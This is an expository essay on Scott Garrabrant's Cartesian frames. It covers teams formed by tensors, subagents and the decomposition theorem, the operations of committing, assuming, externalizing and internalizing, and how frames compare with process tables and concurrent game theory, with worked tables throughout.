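For agents, the tensor describes a team. *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* covers choosing between two agents' options, and its companion *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* (2020) covers using options from both at once. Garrabrant's example is an AI supervisor that controls a mining robot and a drilling robot at the same time. A row of the team's table is one option for each member. A column determines what the first member faces for each option of the second, and vice versa. Both must give the same world for every pair of options,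 which is the condition for a morphism from C to D*.

One of Garrabrant's examples has exactly the same table as the trains. Jack, Kate and Luke vote on whether to have a party, and then someone flips a coin. On heads the majority decides, and on tails one of the three becomes dictator and that person's vote decides. Let the only worlds be "party" and "no party", written 1 and 0. Once duplicate columns are merged, Jack's table is:

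| | no party regardless | Jack's vote decides | party regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| **vote for** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **vote against** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Kate's table is the same. So is the table for two trains in a fixed order, and the one for two stations. The tensor of Jack's and Kate's tables is therefore the six-column table above, with its rows now meaning "both vote for", "only Jack votes for", "only Kate votes for" and "both vote against". Its columns have these two readings:

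| Column | Trains | Voters |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | no arrivals yet | Luke is dictator and votes against |
| **2** | first train at the first station | majority rule, and Luke votes against |
| **3** | both trains have reached only the first station | Kate is dictator |
| **4** | first train has reached both stations, second train neither | Jack is dictator |
| **5** | every arrival but the last | majority rule, and Luke votes for |
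| **6** | every arrival | Luke is dictator and votes for |

The trains move from column 1 to column 6 over time, and by the end all four events have happened. The voters are in only one column and use only one row. "Column 2 comes before column 4" describes a possible journey for the trains, but for the voters it means only that every pair of votes that leads to a party in column 2 also leads to one in column 4.

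Distributivity also makes sense for teams. If one member can choose between two roles, the team has the same table as an agent that can choose between two teams, one for each role.

The tensor of two agents can have rows but no columns. This happens when one agent can ensure a property and the other can prevent it, because no column is consistent with both options. It also happens when an agent that controls anything forms a team with itself, because the team could then make two contradictory choices. Garrabrant concludes that the tensor is for agents that don't overlap. Two processes that both start with nothing done don't have this problem, because they always have at least one joint state, the one where nothing has happened yet. Pratt notes that whether the two processes share events makes no structural difference to orthocurrence.

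### A button that two people can press

The Alignment Newsletter, in its summary of Garrabrant's series by Rohin Shah, explains teams with a big red button. Alice and Bob can each press it, and the only worlds are "pressed" and "not pressed". Alice's table is:

| | Bob presses | Bob doesn't press |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice presses** | pressed | pressed |
| **Alice doesn't press** | pressed | not pressed |

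Bob's table is:

| | Alice presses | Alice doesn't press |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob presses** | pressed | pressed |
| **Bob doesn't press** | pressed | not pressed |

To form the tensor, draw a grid with Alice's options down the side and Bob's along the top. Each word across must be a column of Bob's table, and each word down must be a column of Alice's. Both tables have only the columns "pressed, pressed" and "pressed, not pressed", so every word starts with "pressed". This settles three of the four squares. The last square, where neither Alice nor Bob presses, can contain either world. There are therefore two grids, and the tensor has two columns:

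| | grid 1 | grid 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **both press** | pressed | pressed |
| **only Alice presses** | pressed | pressed |
| **only Bob presses** | pressed | pressed |
| **neither presses** | not pressed | pressed |

If nobody else can reach the button, the team's real table contains only the first column. In the second column, the button goes down although neither member touches it, which would make sense if a third person, Charlie, could also press it.

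You can't tell from Alice's and Bob's tables whether Charlie exists. With Charlie present, Alice's table has four columns, one for each combination of what Bob and Charlie do. Three of these columns are identical, and merging them gives back the table above. So the members' tables are equivalent in both cases, but the teams' tables are not.

The difference affects what the team can control. Without Charlie, the two can decide together whether the button goes down. With the extra column, they can ensure that it does but can't prevent it, so they control nothing.

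### Spurious environments

Garrabrant calls a column spurious when an operation includes it but the situation rules it out. Sums can contain such columns too. Suppose Alice and Bob are in a prisoner's dilemma, and the entries are Alice's payoffs. If she has committed to cooperating, she gets 2 or 0, depending on what Bob does. If she has committed to defecting, she gets 3 or 1. One might expect the sum of these two one-row tables to be Alice's usual table, but it has four columns:

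| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects | Bob copies Alice | Bob does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **cooperate** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **defect** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The last two columns are correct only if Bob can see Alice's move. If he can't, leaving them in could mislead a modeller, because defecting gains Alice one point in each of the first two columns, but cooperating is better for her when Bob copies her move.

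Garrabrant's remedy is to let a modeller delete columns as long as the original agents remain recognisable. A sub-sum of C and D has all the rows of C ⊕ D and a subset of its columns. Keeping only C's rows must give a table biextensionally equivalent to C, and likewise for D. In the prisoner's dilemma, all four payoffs must therefore still appear. Seven of the 16 possible sets of columns meet this condition, including the first two columns alone.

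A sub-tensor likewise has all the rows of C ⊗ D and a subset X of its columns. Moving the second member's options into the environment gives a table with rows A and columns B × X, which must be equivalent to the first member's table, C. Similarly, moving the first member's options gives a table with rows B and columns A × X, which must be equivalent to D. For the button, this rules out the second column alone, because "not pressed" would then never occur. It permits the first column alone, which is the table without Charlie, and both columns together, which is the table with him. Garrabrant later uses sub-tensors to define one kind of subagent, a member of a team.

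These conditions limit the possible tables but don't select one. In the prisoner's dilemma, they also permit a table in which Bob's only policies are to copy Alice or do the opposite. The modeller therefore still needs to know who sees what and who else can act. This seems unavoidable, since the members' tables don't contain that information. A disadvantage is that "the team of Alice and Bob" now refers to a set of possible tables instead of the result of a single operation.

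### Finer worlds restore the team

The missing information can instead go into the worlds. Suppose they record who pressed the button:

| | Bob presses | Bob doesn't press |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice presses** | both pressed | only Alice pressed |
| **Alice doesn't press** | only Bob pressed | nobody pressed |

Bob's table is now the dual of Alice's, so a column of the tensor is a morphism from Alice's table to itself. Each world occurs only once in her table, so the identity is the only such morphism and the tensor has a single column. The team therefore has full control of the button. If Charlie can press it too, the worlds must also include whether he does, and the tensor has two columns, one for each thing he might do.

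*Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* works through a vote without the coin, where the worlds record every ballot. Of the 256 pairs of functions that might be morphisms from Jack's table to the dual of Kate's, only two are morphisms. These give the tensor its two columns, "Luke votes for" and "Luke votes against". If the worlds record only whether there is a party, the tensor has six columns, as with the coin and the dictators. Four of these are spurious under plain majority rule.

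Coarsening preserves sums and products, but not tensors. The columns of a tensor are morphisms, which are pairs of functions that satisfy an equation between entries. Two entries that differ in the detailed description may become equal in the rough one, so more pairs satisfy the equation, and each new morphism adds a column. Forming a team and then coarsening may therefore give fewer columns than coarsening first. It is safer to combine agents at a level of detail where their separate contributions are visible and to drop the details later.

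### Par and the internal hom

Par is hard to use for agents. In the par of C and D, the agent's options are the morphisms from C* to D, and the environment's options are pairs of options from the two original environments. Each original agent must therefore be large enough to contain the other's environment. If anything about the world depends on neither agent, the combined agent has no options. Garrabrant finds few simple examples of two agents that together cover everything in the world, and includes par mainly for completeness, expecting to use it rarely.

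The internal hom, C ⊸ D, is a table whose rows are the morphisms from C to D. Each row is a way for C's agent to fill the place of D's agent. Garrabrant describes the table as D with a hole the shape of C. If one player is removed from a football team, the remaining team doesn't decide what the missing player does or what the opponents and the pitch are like, but it has to cope with both. In the pairs (a, f) that label the columns, a corresponds to what the missing player does and f to the opponents and the pitch.

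In the example of the driver whose two roads became three, there is only one morphism from the smaller table to the larger. The internal hom therefore has one row and six columns, one column for each pair of a road and a kind of weather for which the morphism equation must hold.

A reader of Garrabrant's post suggested using the internal hom to model a role in an organisation, which any suitable person could fill. But the reader found that the internal hom describes a vacancy in one particular frame, not the role in general, and that attempts to combine several roles led to contradictions.

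Pratt interprets the internal hom of two processes as observation. In the grid of trains and stations, the first train's row records how far that train has got along the line, while the second train's row may show an earlier stage of the journey. So the state of the line depends on which train one observes it from. Formally, the internal hom from the trains to the dual of the stations is the six-column table with its rows and columns exchanged, so the same table describes both interaction and observation.

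## Subagents

The tensor builds a team from its members. Conversely, one can start with two existing frames and check whether the agent of one is part of the agent of the other. Garrabrant calls such a part a subagent, a term that covers two relationships that may seem unrelated. A football player is a subagent of the team, and a person who has committed to carrying an umbrella is a subagent of the same person before the commitment, who had more options.

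*Embedded Agency* discusses both relationships, in one section about delegating to a successor and another about keeping an agent's parts from working against it. Early drafts used the word "subagent" in both sections' titles. Garrabrant argues for treating the relationships as cases of one concept, partly because one short definition covers both.

### The definition

Let ⊥ (pronounced "bottom") be the frame whose agent picks a world. It has one row for each world in W and a single column j, and the entry in row w is w.

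C is a subagent of D, written C ◃ D, if every morphism φ from C to ⊥ factors through D, meaning that φ equals some morphism φ₀ from C to D followed by some morphism φ₁ from D to ⊥.

Let C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆), and let (g, h) be a morphism from C to ⊥. The function h sends the single column j to some column e of C. The morphism equation then forces g(a) = a · e for every row a, so e determines the whole morphism. Every column of C gives a morphism in this way, so the morphisms from C to ⊥ correspond exactly to the columns of C.

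Likewise, the morphisms from D to ⊥ correspond to the columns of D. Following a morphism (g, h) from C to D with the morphism for a column f of D gives the morphism for the column h(f) of C. So C is a subagent of D exactly when every column e of C equals h(f) for some morphism (g, h) from C to D and some column f of D. Garrabrant calls this the covering definition because the morphisms from C to D together cover the columns of C.

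In one of his examples, Alice and Bob are choosing between cake and pie, and Alice is in charge. She can choose either dessert or leave the decision to Bob:

| | Bob would pick cake | Bob would pick pie |
|---|---|---|
| **pick cake** | cake | cake |
| **pick pie** | pie | pie |
| **let Bob decide** | cake | pie |

The pair as a whole has a smaller table, because Bob is no longer part of the environment:

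| | the only column |
|---|---|
| **pick cake** | cake |
| **pick pie** | pie |

Alice's table has two morphisms to the pair's table. One sends "let Bob decide" to "pick cake" and sends the pair's only column back to "Bob would pick cake". The other sends "let Bob decide" to "pick pie" and the pair's column back to "Bob would pick pie". Alice is a subagent of the pair because the two morphisms together cover both of her columns, which neither does alone.

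The definition also implies that every world that occurs in C must occur in D, since a · e = g(a) ⋆ f. This helps to rule out subagents. For example, if Alice could tip the waiter and the worlds recorded the tip, she would not be a subagent of a pair whose only options are cake and pie.

### A game for the superagent's choice

Another definition is easier to understand in terms of agency. It describes the subagent as playing a game whose outcomes are the larger agent's options.

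Let Z be a frame with rows Y, columns X and entries y ⋄ x that are options of D. Placing Z inside D gives a frame D°(Z) with rows Y and columns X × F. Its entry in row y and column (x, f) is

(y ⋄ x) ⋆ f.

For a football player, y is what the player does, x is what the teammates do, and y ⋄ x is what the team does. The opponents and the pitch supply f, which together with y ⋄ x determines the outcome of the match. Teammates and opponents are both part of the player's environment, so a column of D°(Z) is a pair (x, f).

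By the currying definition, C is a subagent of D if C is biextensionally equivalent to D°(Z) for some Z. (Currying means giving a function its arguments one at a time.) In the dessert example, Z is Alice's table with the desserts replaced by the pair's options, "pick cake" and "pick pie".

To see why the two definitions agree, suppose the morphisms from C to D cover every column of C. Let Z have the rows of C and one column for each morphism (g, h), with the entry g(a) in row a. Then D°(Z) has the entry g(a) ⋆ f in row a and column ((g, h), f). By the morphism equation this equals a · h(f), so the column is a copy of the column h(f) of C. Every column of C is h(f) for some morphism (g, h) and some f, so D°(Z) and C differ only in duplicate columns.

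Conversely, suppose C is D°(Z). Each column x of Z gives a morphism from C to D, which sends a row y to y ⋄ x and a column f back to (x, f). Every column of C has the form (x, f), so these morphisms cover them all. Merging duplicates does not affect either direction of the argument.

### Commitments and teams

The two relationships that Garrabrant started from correspond to two special kinds of Z.

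If Z has only one column, the subagent's choice alone determines which of D's options results. C is then an additive subagent of D, written C ◃₊ D. C's agent faces the same environment as D's agent but may have fewer options, for example after making a commitment.

If every option of D occurs somewhere in Z, then C is a multiplicative subagent of D, written C ◃ₓ D. C's agent is a member of a team, and together the members can produce everything the team can do.

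*Additive* and *multiplicative* refer to the sum and the tensor. Both relations have equivalent definitions that don't mention Z, and these use three sets P, Q and R and a function f with values in W:

| | Additive subagent | Multiplicative subagent |
|---|---|---|
| **Rows and columns of C** | P and R | P and Q × R |
| **Rows and columns of D** | Q and R, where P is a subset of Q | P × Q and R |
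| **Entries** | f(q, r) | f(p, q, r) |
| **What C lacks** | the options it gave up | the other members' choices |
| **Garrabrant's name for the missing part** | brother | sister |

The descriptions of C and D need to hold only up to biextensional equivalence. The brother of someone who has committed to carrying an umbrella is the version of that person who committed to leaving it at home. The sister of a football player is the rest of the team.

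Alice is a multiplicative subagent of the pair because both of the pair's options occur in Z. The driver with two roads is an additive subagent of the driver with three, since removing the toll road from the larger table gives the smaller one.

Alice could also commit to never letting Bob decide. This removes the last row of her table and makes her two columns identical. Merging the columns gives exactly the pair's table. So the pair is an additive subagent of Alice and Alice is a multiplicative subagent of the pair, even though their tables are not equivalent.

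If C has at least one column and is a subagent of D, there is a morphism from C to D, so D's agent can control everything C's agent can. Alice and the pair are subagents of each other, so they have the same control over dessert, and a subagent need not be a smaller agent. Garrabrant conjectured that finite frames are mutual subagents only when one can be turned into the other by adding and deleting options like "let Bob decide", which resemble mixed strategies in game theory.

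### The decomposition theorem

Many subagents are neither purely additive nor purely multiplicative. Suppose a group of children can play either baseball or football. Alice the football player is a subagent of the undecided group, but the group has options that no football team has. One can still get from the group to Alice in two steps. The group becomes the football team by committing to football, and Alice is a member of that team.

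By the decomposition theorem, C ◃ D if and only if there is a frame M such that C ◃ₓ M and M ◃₊ D.

To prove it, suppose C ◃ D. By the currying definition, there is a frame Z with entries in B, the options of D, such that C is equivalent to D°(Z). Let B′ be the set of options that occur in Z, and let M be D with only the rows in B′. M has some of D's rows and all of its columns, so M ◃₊ D.

The entries of D°(Z) have the form (y ⋄ x) ⋆ f, and y ⋄ x is always in B′. Deleting the other rows therefore changes no entry, so M°(Z) is the same frame as D°(Z), and C is equivalent to M°(Z). By our choice of B′, every option of M occurs in Z, so C ◃ₓ M.

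For the converse, both special kinds of subagent are subagents by the currying definition, so it is enough to show that a subagent of a subagent is a subagent. If C ◃ M and M ◃ D, any morphism from C to ⊥ factors into a morphism from C to M and one from M to ⊥. The morphism from M to ⊥ factors into one from M to D and one from D to ⊥. Composing the morphisms from C to M and from M to D gives a morphism from C to D, so the original morphism factors through D, and C ◃ D.

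### Sub-environments

C is a sub-environment of D if the dual of D is a subagent of the dual of C. The name is easy to get backwards, because D's environment is part of C's. For example, if deleting some of C's columns gives D, then C is an additive sub-environment of D.

A member of a team is both a subagent and a sub-environment of the team. For example, a football player's environment includes both teammates and opponents, while the team's includes only opponents, so the team's environment is part of the player's. Garrabrant proves that C is a multiplicative subagent of D exactly when it is both a subagent and a sub-environment of D.

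Additive sub-environments give another description of morphisms. There is a morphism from C to D exactly when, up to duplicates, C can be turned into D by deleting columns and then adding rows. The table between these two steps is the filled crossword.

### Four operations on Alice's dinner

Garrabrant defines four operations that build these related frames from a given one. Shah illustrates them in the Alignment Newsletter with Alice's dinner. She can cook or eat out. If she cooks, she has to pick a recipe, and if she eats out, she has to pick a restaurant. Give her two recipes and two restaurants, and add weather that she can neither control nor observe:

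| | dry | rain |
|---|---|---|
| **cook soup** | soup, dry | soup, rain |
| **cook curry** | curry, dry | curry, rain |
| **go out for pizza** | pizza, dry | pizza, rain |
| **go out for sushi** | sushi, dry | sushi, rain |

**Committing** to a property S keeps only the rows whose entries all satisfy S. If Alice commits to eating out, she keeps the last two rows, and if she commits to cooking, she keeps the first two. Both results are additive subagents of the original Alice, and here they are brothers. In general, committing to S and committing to its opposite can both drop the same row. If Alice had the option "go to the beach café, but cook soup if rain has closed it", neither commitment would keep that row.

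**Assuming** S means keeping only the columns whose entries all lie in S. Assuming dry weather leaves only the first column. Alice still has her four options, but rain is no longer possible.

**Externalizing** hands a choice to the environment. Take the choice between cooking and eating out. Put two rows in the same group if they agree about it in every column, which gives a cooking group and an eating-out group. The environment now picks the group b as well as the column e. The agent picks a function q that names one row from each group in advance, and the resulting world is q(b) · e:

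| | cook, dry | cook, rain | eat out, dry | eat out, rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **soup or pizza** | soup, dry | soup, rain | pizza, dry | pizza, rain |
| **soup or sushi** | soup, dry | soup, rain | sushi, dry | sushi, rain |
| **curry or pizza** | curry, dry | curry, rain | pizza, dry | pizza, rain |
| **curry or sushi** | curry, dry | curry, rain | sushi, dry | sushi, rain |

Shah interprets this agent as the part of Alice that carries out whatever goal a higher-level planner sets. This part is a multiplicative subagent of Alice, and its sister is the planner, which has two rows, "cook" and "eat out", and eight columns, one for each combination of the other part's plan and the weather. The part that carries out the plan has as many options as Alice, but they are less specific. For instance, it can ensure "soup or pizza" but not soup.

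**Internalizing** gives the agent control over a choice. Two columns belong to the same group if they agree about the choice in every row. The agent picks a row a and a group f, the environment picks a function q that names one column from each group, and the resulting world is a · q(f). Internalizing the weather gives Alice eight rows, one for each meal in each kind of weather, and leaves a single column. The original Alice is a multiplicative subagent of this more powerful Alice.

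Repeating any of these operations has no further effect. For example, once Alice has handed a choice to the environment, she has no part of it left to hand over.

### Why externalizing and internalizing may not cancel out

Internalizing reverses externalizing only in some cases, although *Cartesian Frames* calls it the inverse. Shah gives a counterexample in which the choice already belongs to the environment. If Alice doesn't control the weather, externalizing it leaves her frame unchanged. Internalizing it afterwards gives her control of the weather, which she didn't have at the start.

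Externalizing Alice's choice between cooking and eating out and then internalizing it may not restore the original frame. It does in Shah's version of the dinner, which has no weather, but not when weather is included. Externalizing the choice gives the environment four columns: "cook, dry", "cook, rain", "eat out, dry" and "eat out, rain". After the agent takes the choice back, each of the environment's columns specifies the weather separately for cooking and for eating out. There are again four columns, and two of them were not in the original frame: "dry if she cooks, rain if she eats out", and the reverse.

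The possible combinations, with duplicates merged, are:

| Steps, starting from 4 rows and 2 columns | Rows | Columns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Externalize cooking or eating out, then internalize it** | 4 | 4 | the weather can depend on Alice's choice |
| **Internalize cooking or eating out, then externalize it** | 4 | 4 | the environment decides whether she cooks |
| **Externalize the weather, then internalize it** | 8 | 1 | Alice decides the weather |
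| **Internalize the weather, then externalize it** | 16 | 2 | Alice can choose her meal according to the weather |

The last line is the test for observability, and the frame changes because Alice couldn't observe the weather. By duality, if a frame has at least one column, externalizing and then internalizing restores it exactly when the environment could already respond to the agent's choice. The weather can't respond to dinner plans, so a modeller who moves a choice out of the agent and back has to delete the two new columns by hand.

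### Is the general definition too obscure?

Shah's newsletter explains teams, commitments and all four operations, but leaves out the general definition of a subagent because he found it too unintuitive. That is a fair complaint about the version with ⊥, which doesn't show why C should be called a part of D. His readers lose little, though, because by the decomposition theorem they can get every subagent by combining commitments and teams.

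In an interview with Filan, *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), Garrabrant acknowledges that the definition is short but opaque. He justifies it by arguing that it agrees with the more intuitive definitions and that its simplicity suggests it picks out a real distinction.

He also restates it there as "D screens off C from the world", meaning that once you know what D does, learning what C does tells you nothing more about what happens. His example is a team that deals with the outside world only through an official channel. The members may argue at length on their internal discussion platform, but if you already know the team's output, reading the arguments tells you nothing more about its effects.

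This is much easier to grasp, but it isn't quite the same relation. Garrabrant formulated it for finite factored sets, his later theory, where swapping C and the world leaves the condition unchanged. The subagent relation on frames doesn't have this symmetry, and he thinks the translation may lose something.

### Does it admit too much?

By this definition, every agent is a subagent of itself, just as every set is a subset of itself. It is harder to accept that every agent is also a subagent of ⊥, the agent that picks the world, or that a frame with rows but no columns is a subagent of every frame. The last case holds because such a frame has no morphisms to ⊥, so none can fail to factor.

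A subagent may have only one option. For example, a guest who will go along with whatever Alice decides, and who knows only that they are eating out, has a frame with one row and four columns, one for each combination of restaurant and weather. The comments under Garrabrant's post *Subagents of Cartesian Frames* give a test for whether such a bystander is a subagent of a given agent. The rows of the agent's table that cannot break the promise made to the bystander must together contain every world the promise allows. Here the promise is that they will eat out, and Alice's two restaurant rows contain all four worlds in which they do, so the guest is a subagent of Alice.

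A category theorist commenting on the same post points out that mathematicians already have a stricter standard notion of a part, called a subobject. Roughly, it requires a single morphism that sends different rows to different rows and covers every column. An agent after a commitment can meet this condition, but Alice as a member of the dessert pair can't, because she has three rows and the pair has two. The stricter notion would exclude some of the team members Garrabrant wanted to include.

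In a related question about screening off, Filan asks whether some restriction on what counts as an agent could remove the unwanted symmetry. Garrabrant replies that it could, but he sees no good reason to add one. Part of his aim is to avoid deciding what counts as an agent, and he finds it useful that the definitions also apply to things nobody would call agents.

This reply seems right, but it means that the name "subagent" suggests more than the relation establishes. The relation tests whether a part has any influence that bypasses the whole, which is useful to know about a company. *Cartesian Frames* gives the example of a personal assistant who is part of the sales department and the corporation but not the finance department. An employee who secretly sells the company's plans to a rival is not a subagent of the company if none of the company's official options lead to the rival having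 the plans. The test doesn't determine whether the employee, the sales department or the company should be called an agent.

### Conflicting aims

Frames represent what an agent could do but not what it wants. A saboteur who works only through official channels, by giving bad advice in meetings, therefore has the same table as a loyal colleague in the same job and is just as much a subagent of the company.

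This is a serious limitation for finding out whether an agent's parts might work against it. For example, the forum post *managed vs unmanaged agency* distinguishes subagents by how closely the larger agent manages them, and those it manages closely partly become its instruments. Two subagents could differ in this way and still have identical tables.

*Cartesian Frames* leaves aims to be added to the theory later. It suggests asking whether the members' values match the group's, how much misalignment a group can tolerate before it stops acting successfully, and which members it is most important to keep aligned, but it doesn't answer these questions. It says that adding utilities should be fairly straightforward, since one can replace each world with a number for how much an agent values it. For now, the theory can identify which outcomes a disloyal member could prevent, but not whether the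 member would want to prevent them.

### Members and groups in other theories

Garrabrant's slides, also titled *Cartesian Frames*, list game theory as one of the theory's three conceptual sources, along with Hutter's model of agents and Pearl's work on causality. The link is clearest for teams. Let P, Q and R be the strategies of one player, the player's teammates and their opponents, and let f give the outcome for each combination. This is an ordinary game without the payoffs. Grouping P and Q as the agent gives the team's frame, and grouping Q and R as the environment gives the player's frame. Game theorists normally fix the players and then ask which will cooperate, whereas Garrabrant compares different ways of grouping the same choices.

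Cartesian frames capture commitment only partly. Game theorists have long recognised that giving up options can help a player, because opponents who know about the commitment may change their plans. Committing in a Cartesian frame deletes rows and leaves the columns unchanged, so it never gives the agent control over anything new. To represent the benefit, a modeller would need columns that depend on the commitment, and preferences to explain the opponents' responses.

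The *Cartesian Frames* paper cites *Group Agency* (2011), in which the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit begin with attitudes instead of options. For them, a group is an agent if it has beliefs and aims of its own and acts on them. Forming these from the members' attitudes is difficult because majority votes on connected questions can commit a group to a contradiction even when every member is consistent. Preferences present a similar difficulty. Kenneth Arrow's theorem in social choice theory shows that no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking meets a short list of reasonable conditions.

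Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild point out two differences from the social choice approach. Frames combine actions instead of preferences, and a group's options can differ from those of its members, whereas in Arrow's setting everyone ranks the same alternatives. They also contrast frames with studies in which a group counts as rational when all its members succeed, and so has no actions of its own. A team in their theory has its own table, so one can judge it by the same standards as an individual, such as whether it maximises expected utility. That test still needs a utility function for the group, which brings back the problem of forming a group's aims from those of its members.

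## Order in time

The rows of a Cartesian frame can be policies for a whole lifetime and its entries complete histories, but the frame does not mark any part of a history as earlier than another. Tables of events and states were made to express order, so they may offer a way to add it to frames. How much must be added depends on how much order frames already contain.

### Externalizing the past

*Time in Cartesian Frames* recovers time by externalizing, the operation that transfers one of an agent's choices to its environment. In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah illustrates the method with a chess game in which Alice plays White and Bob plays Black. Each row of Alice's table is a complete strategy, specifying a move for every position she could face, and each entry is a whole game.

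Bob's first move is not observable in this table. To observe it, Alice would need every policy that depends on it, including "open with the king's pawn if Bob replies with his king's pawn, and with the queen's pawn otherwise". She can't follow that policy because she has to open before Bob replies. Externalizing her first move makes Bob's first move observable, because the environment then supplies her opening along with Bob's play, and all her remaining choices come after his reply. Externalizing her next move does the same for Bob's next reply. By her third move, Alice can observe Bob's first two moves but no longer controls her own first two.

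In Garrabrant's example, Yosef picks the first digit of a three-digit binary number, Zoe picks the second, and Yosef picks the third. Yosef has two choices for the first digit and four policies for the third (0, 1, copy Zoe's digit or reverse it), which gives eight rows. Zoe has the corresponding four policies for responding to Yosef's first digit, which gives four columns.

If we externalize the first digit, there are still four columns after merging duplicates, one for each combination of the first two digits. But there are now 16 rows, one for each way of choosing the third digit given the first two. Yosef has more rows to choose from but less control, because he no longer chooses the first digit and each row has to specify what he would do after either value of it.

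Garrabrant represents a moment by a partition of the worlds into non-overlapping groups. Two worlds belong to the same group if their histories agree up to that moment, so later moments give finer partitions. A property is observable after a given moment if it is observable once we externalize that moment's partition. He proves that as the partition gets finer, the agent never gains a controllable property and never loses an observable one. Once the whole history has been externalized, the agent has only one row, controls nothing and observes everything.

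After Bob's reply, Alice's table still contains the games in which he replied differently. In Garrabrant's view of time, worlds only become distinguishable. He prefers this to a view in which each new fact eliminates worlds.

The modeller still has to supply the partitions, and the theorem requires only that each one refines the one before. It also holds if we externalize Yosef's number backwards, starting with the third digit, so the loss of control does not show that a sequence of partitions follows the real order of events.

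Observability is a better test. Suppose we externalize only the third digit. Zoe's digit is not observable, because in a column where the third digit is always 0 and Zoe copies the first, Yosef's choice of the first digit also determines hers. Externalizing Yosef's first move makes her digit observable, but externalizing only his last move does not, so the table contains some information about the order. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* describes much of the project in these terms. Game theorists routinely convert a tree of moves into a table of strategies, and Garrabrant wants to know how much of the tree one can recover from the table.

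### Two events in three orders

The smallest test case has one event on each side. The comparison below is a new one, made for this purpose, and does not come from Garrabrant or from the concurrency literature. The agent may or may not do *a*, and the environment may or may not do *b*, so there are four worlds: both, *a* only, *b* only and neither. If neither side can respond to the other, the frame is 2 × 2:

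| | b happens | b doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| **do a** | both | a only |
| **don't do a** | b only | neither |

If the environment sees whether *a* has happened before it acts, it has four policies, and the frame is 2 × 4:

| | always b | never b | b only if a happened | b only if a didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **do a** | both | a only | both | a only |
| **don't do a** | b only | neither | neither | b only |

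If the agent sees *b* first, the frame is 4 × 2:

| | b happens | b doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| **do a** | both | a only |
| **don't do a** | b only | neither |
| **do a only if b happened** | both | neither |
| **do a only if b didn't** | b only | a only |

The four worlds are the same each time. The order of moves affects only the number of policies, because whoever moves later can respond and so has more of them. In chess, for example, White has 20 possible first moves and Black has 20 replies to each, so a table for just these two moves has 20 rows and 20²⁰ (about 10²⁶) columns.

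Morphisms exist from the 2 × 4 frame to the 2 × 2 frame and from the 2 × 2 frame to the 4 × 2 frame, but none exist in the other direction. So in Garrabrant's ordering by strength, the agent is weakest when the environment can respond to it and strongest when it can respond to the environment.

The agent's inputs and outputs don't always reveal the order. In both the 2 × 2 and the 2 × 4 frames, the agent controls whether *a* happens and observes nothing of interest. Finding the difference requires taking the dual and looking at what the environment can observe.

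The order in these tables also reflects information, not clock time. If two people cast secret ballots an hour apart, neither can respond to the other, so the frame is 2 × 2, as if they had voted together. The order of information is usually what matters for a decision, but a frame cannot show that one event came before another if nobody could use that fact.

### Events that overlap

Pratt needed a third value, "in progress", to distinguish independent events, which may overlap, from interleaved events, which may not. If a frame's worlds record only which events happened, two events lead to the world "both" whether or not they overlap, so the independent and interleaved processes have the same 2 × 2 table.

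We can restore the difference by adding the timing to the worlds. Suppose the environment decides when *b* happens:

| | b early | b late | b during a's time slot | no b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **do a** | b, then a | a, then b | a and b overlap | a only |
| **don't do a** | b only | b only | b only | neither |

This is the frame for independent events. Interleaving removes the column where the events overlap and leaves three. If *a* and *b* are deposits into the same account, the removed column is the one where the bank can lose a deposit. Dropping the timing from the worlds and merging duplicate columns turns both tables back into the 2 × 2 frame.

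To write this table, we had to let the environment determine the timing. A process table doesn't need such a decision, because its columns don't belong to the agent or the environment. It also includes unfinished states, so "*a* only" means that *b* may still happen, whereas in a frame it means that *b* never happened. Process tables therefore describe order in more detail than frames do, but they don't distinguish agent from environment.

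### Event structures with two players

Silvain Rideau and Glynn Winskel combined order and ownership in 2011. *Games and Strategies as Event Structures* (Castellan, Clairambault and colleagues, 2016) gives a full account of their theory. A game is an event structure (a set of events with rules about which come first and which exclude each other) in which every event belongs to either Player or Opponent. Player represents the system under study, which may be a team, and Opponent represents everything outside it.

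The dual of a game swaps the owners of the moves and keeps their order. This matches duality for Cartesian frames, which swaps agent and environment, but differs from duality for process tables, which turns events into states.

A strategy is also an event structure whose events are moves in the game. In a game between a customer and a drinks machine, for example, the customer, as Opponent, owns the coin and the two buttons, and the machine, as Player, owns the coffee and the tea. The game does not order these five events. The machine's strategy adds the constraints that each drink requires the coin and the matching button, and that the machine serves only one drink. If the customer presses both buttons, either drink may come out.

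Player's strategy may not block a move that the game allows Opponent to make, and the only direct dependence it may add is to make one of Player's moves wait for one of Opponent's. Both conditions follow from the requirement that delay must not change a strategy. The copycat strategy models delay by sitting between two copies of a game and forwarding each move from one to the other, as a slow network might. Castellan and colleagues prove that the strategies copycat leaves unchanged are exactly those that meet the two conditions. For example, a machine that relied on two of its own messages arriving in a fixed order would fail, because the network could deliver them in the opposite order.

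The ban on blocking resembles an assumption built into every Cartesian frame, that any row can meet any column. But in a concurrent game, the players can also wait for each other. Take *a* and *b* again, with *a* belonging to Player and *b* to Opponent, and with no order between them. If we leave out strategies that choose at random, Player can never do *a*, do it without waiting, or do it after *b*. Opponent has the corresponding three strategies. Playing every pair of strategies against each other gives a frame, which is again a new calculation:

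| | never b | b without waiting | b after a |
|---|---|---|---|
| **never a** | neither | b only | neither |
| **a without waiting** | a only | both | both |
| **a after b** | neither | both | neither |

In the bottom right corner each player waits for the other, so nothing happens. Castellan and colleagues give the example of a drug deal in which the dealer waits for the money and the buyer waits for the drug.

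The policies alone don't determine the entry in that corner. "I pay if you deliver, and not otherwise" and "I deliver if you pay, and not otherwise" are consistent with both a completed deal and no deal, so a modeller who had only the policies would have to pick one. The causal order makes the entry "no deal", because play begins with nothing done and neither event can go first. A process table leaves the same ambiguity. The buyer's and the dealer's tables share only the states "neither" and "both". Pratt reads the resulting two-column table as synchrony, while van Glabbeek and Plotkin turn it into a deadlock, which is also the result in concurrent games.

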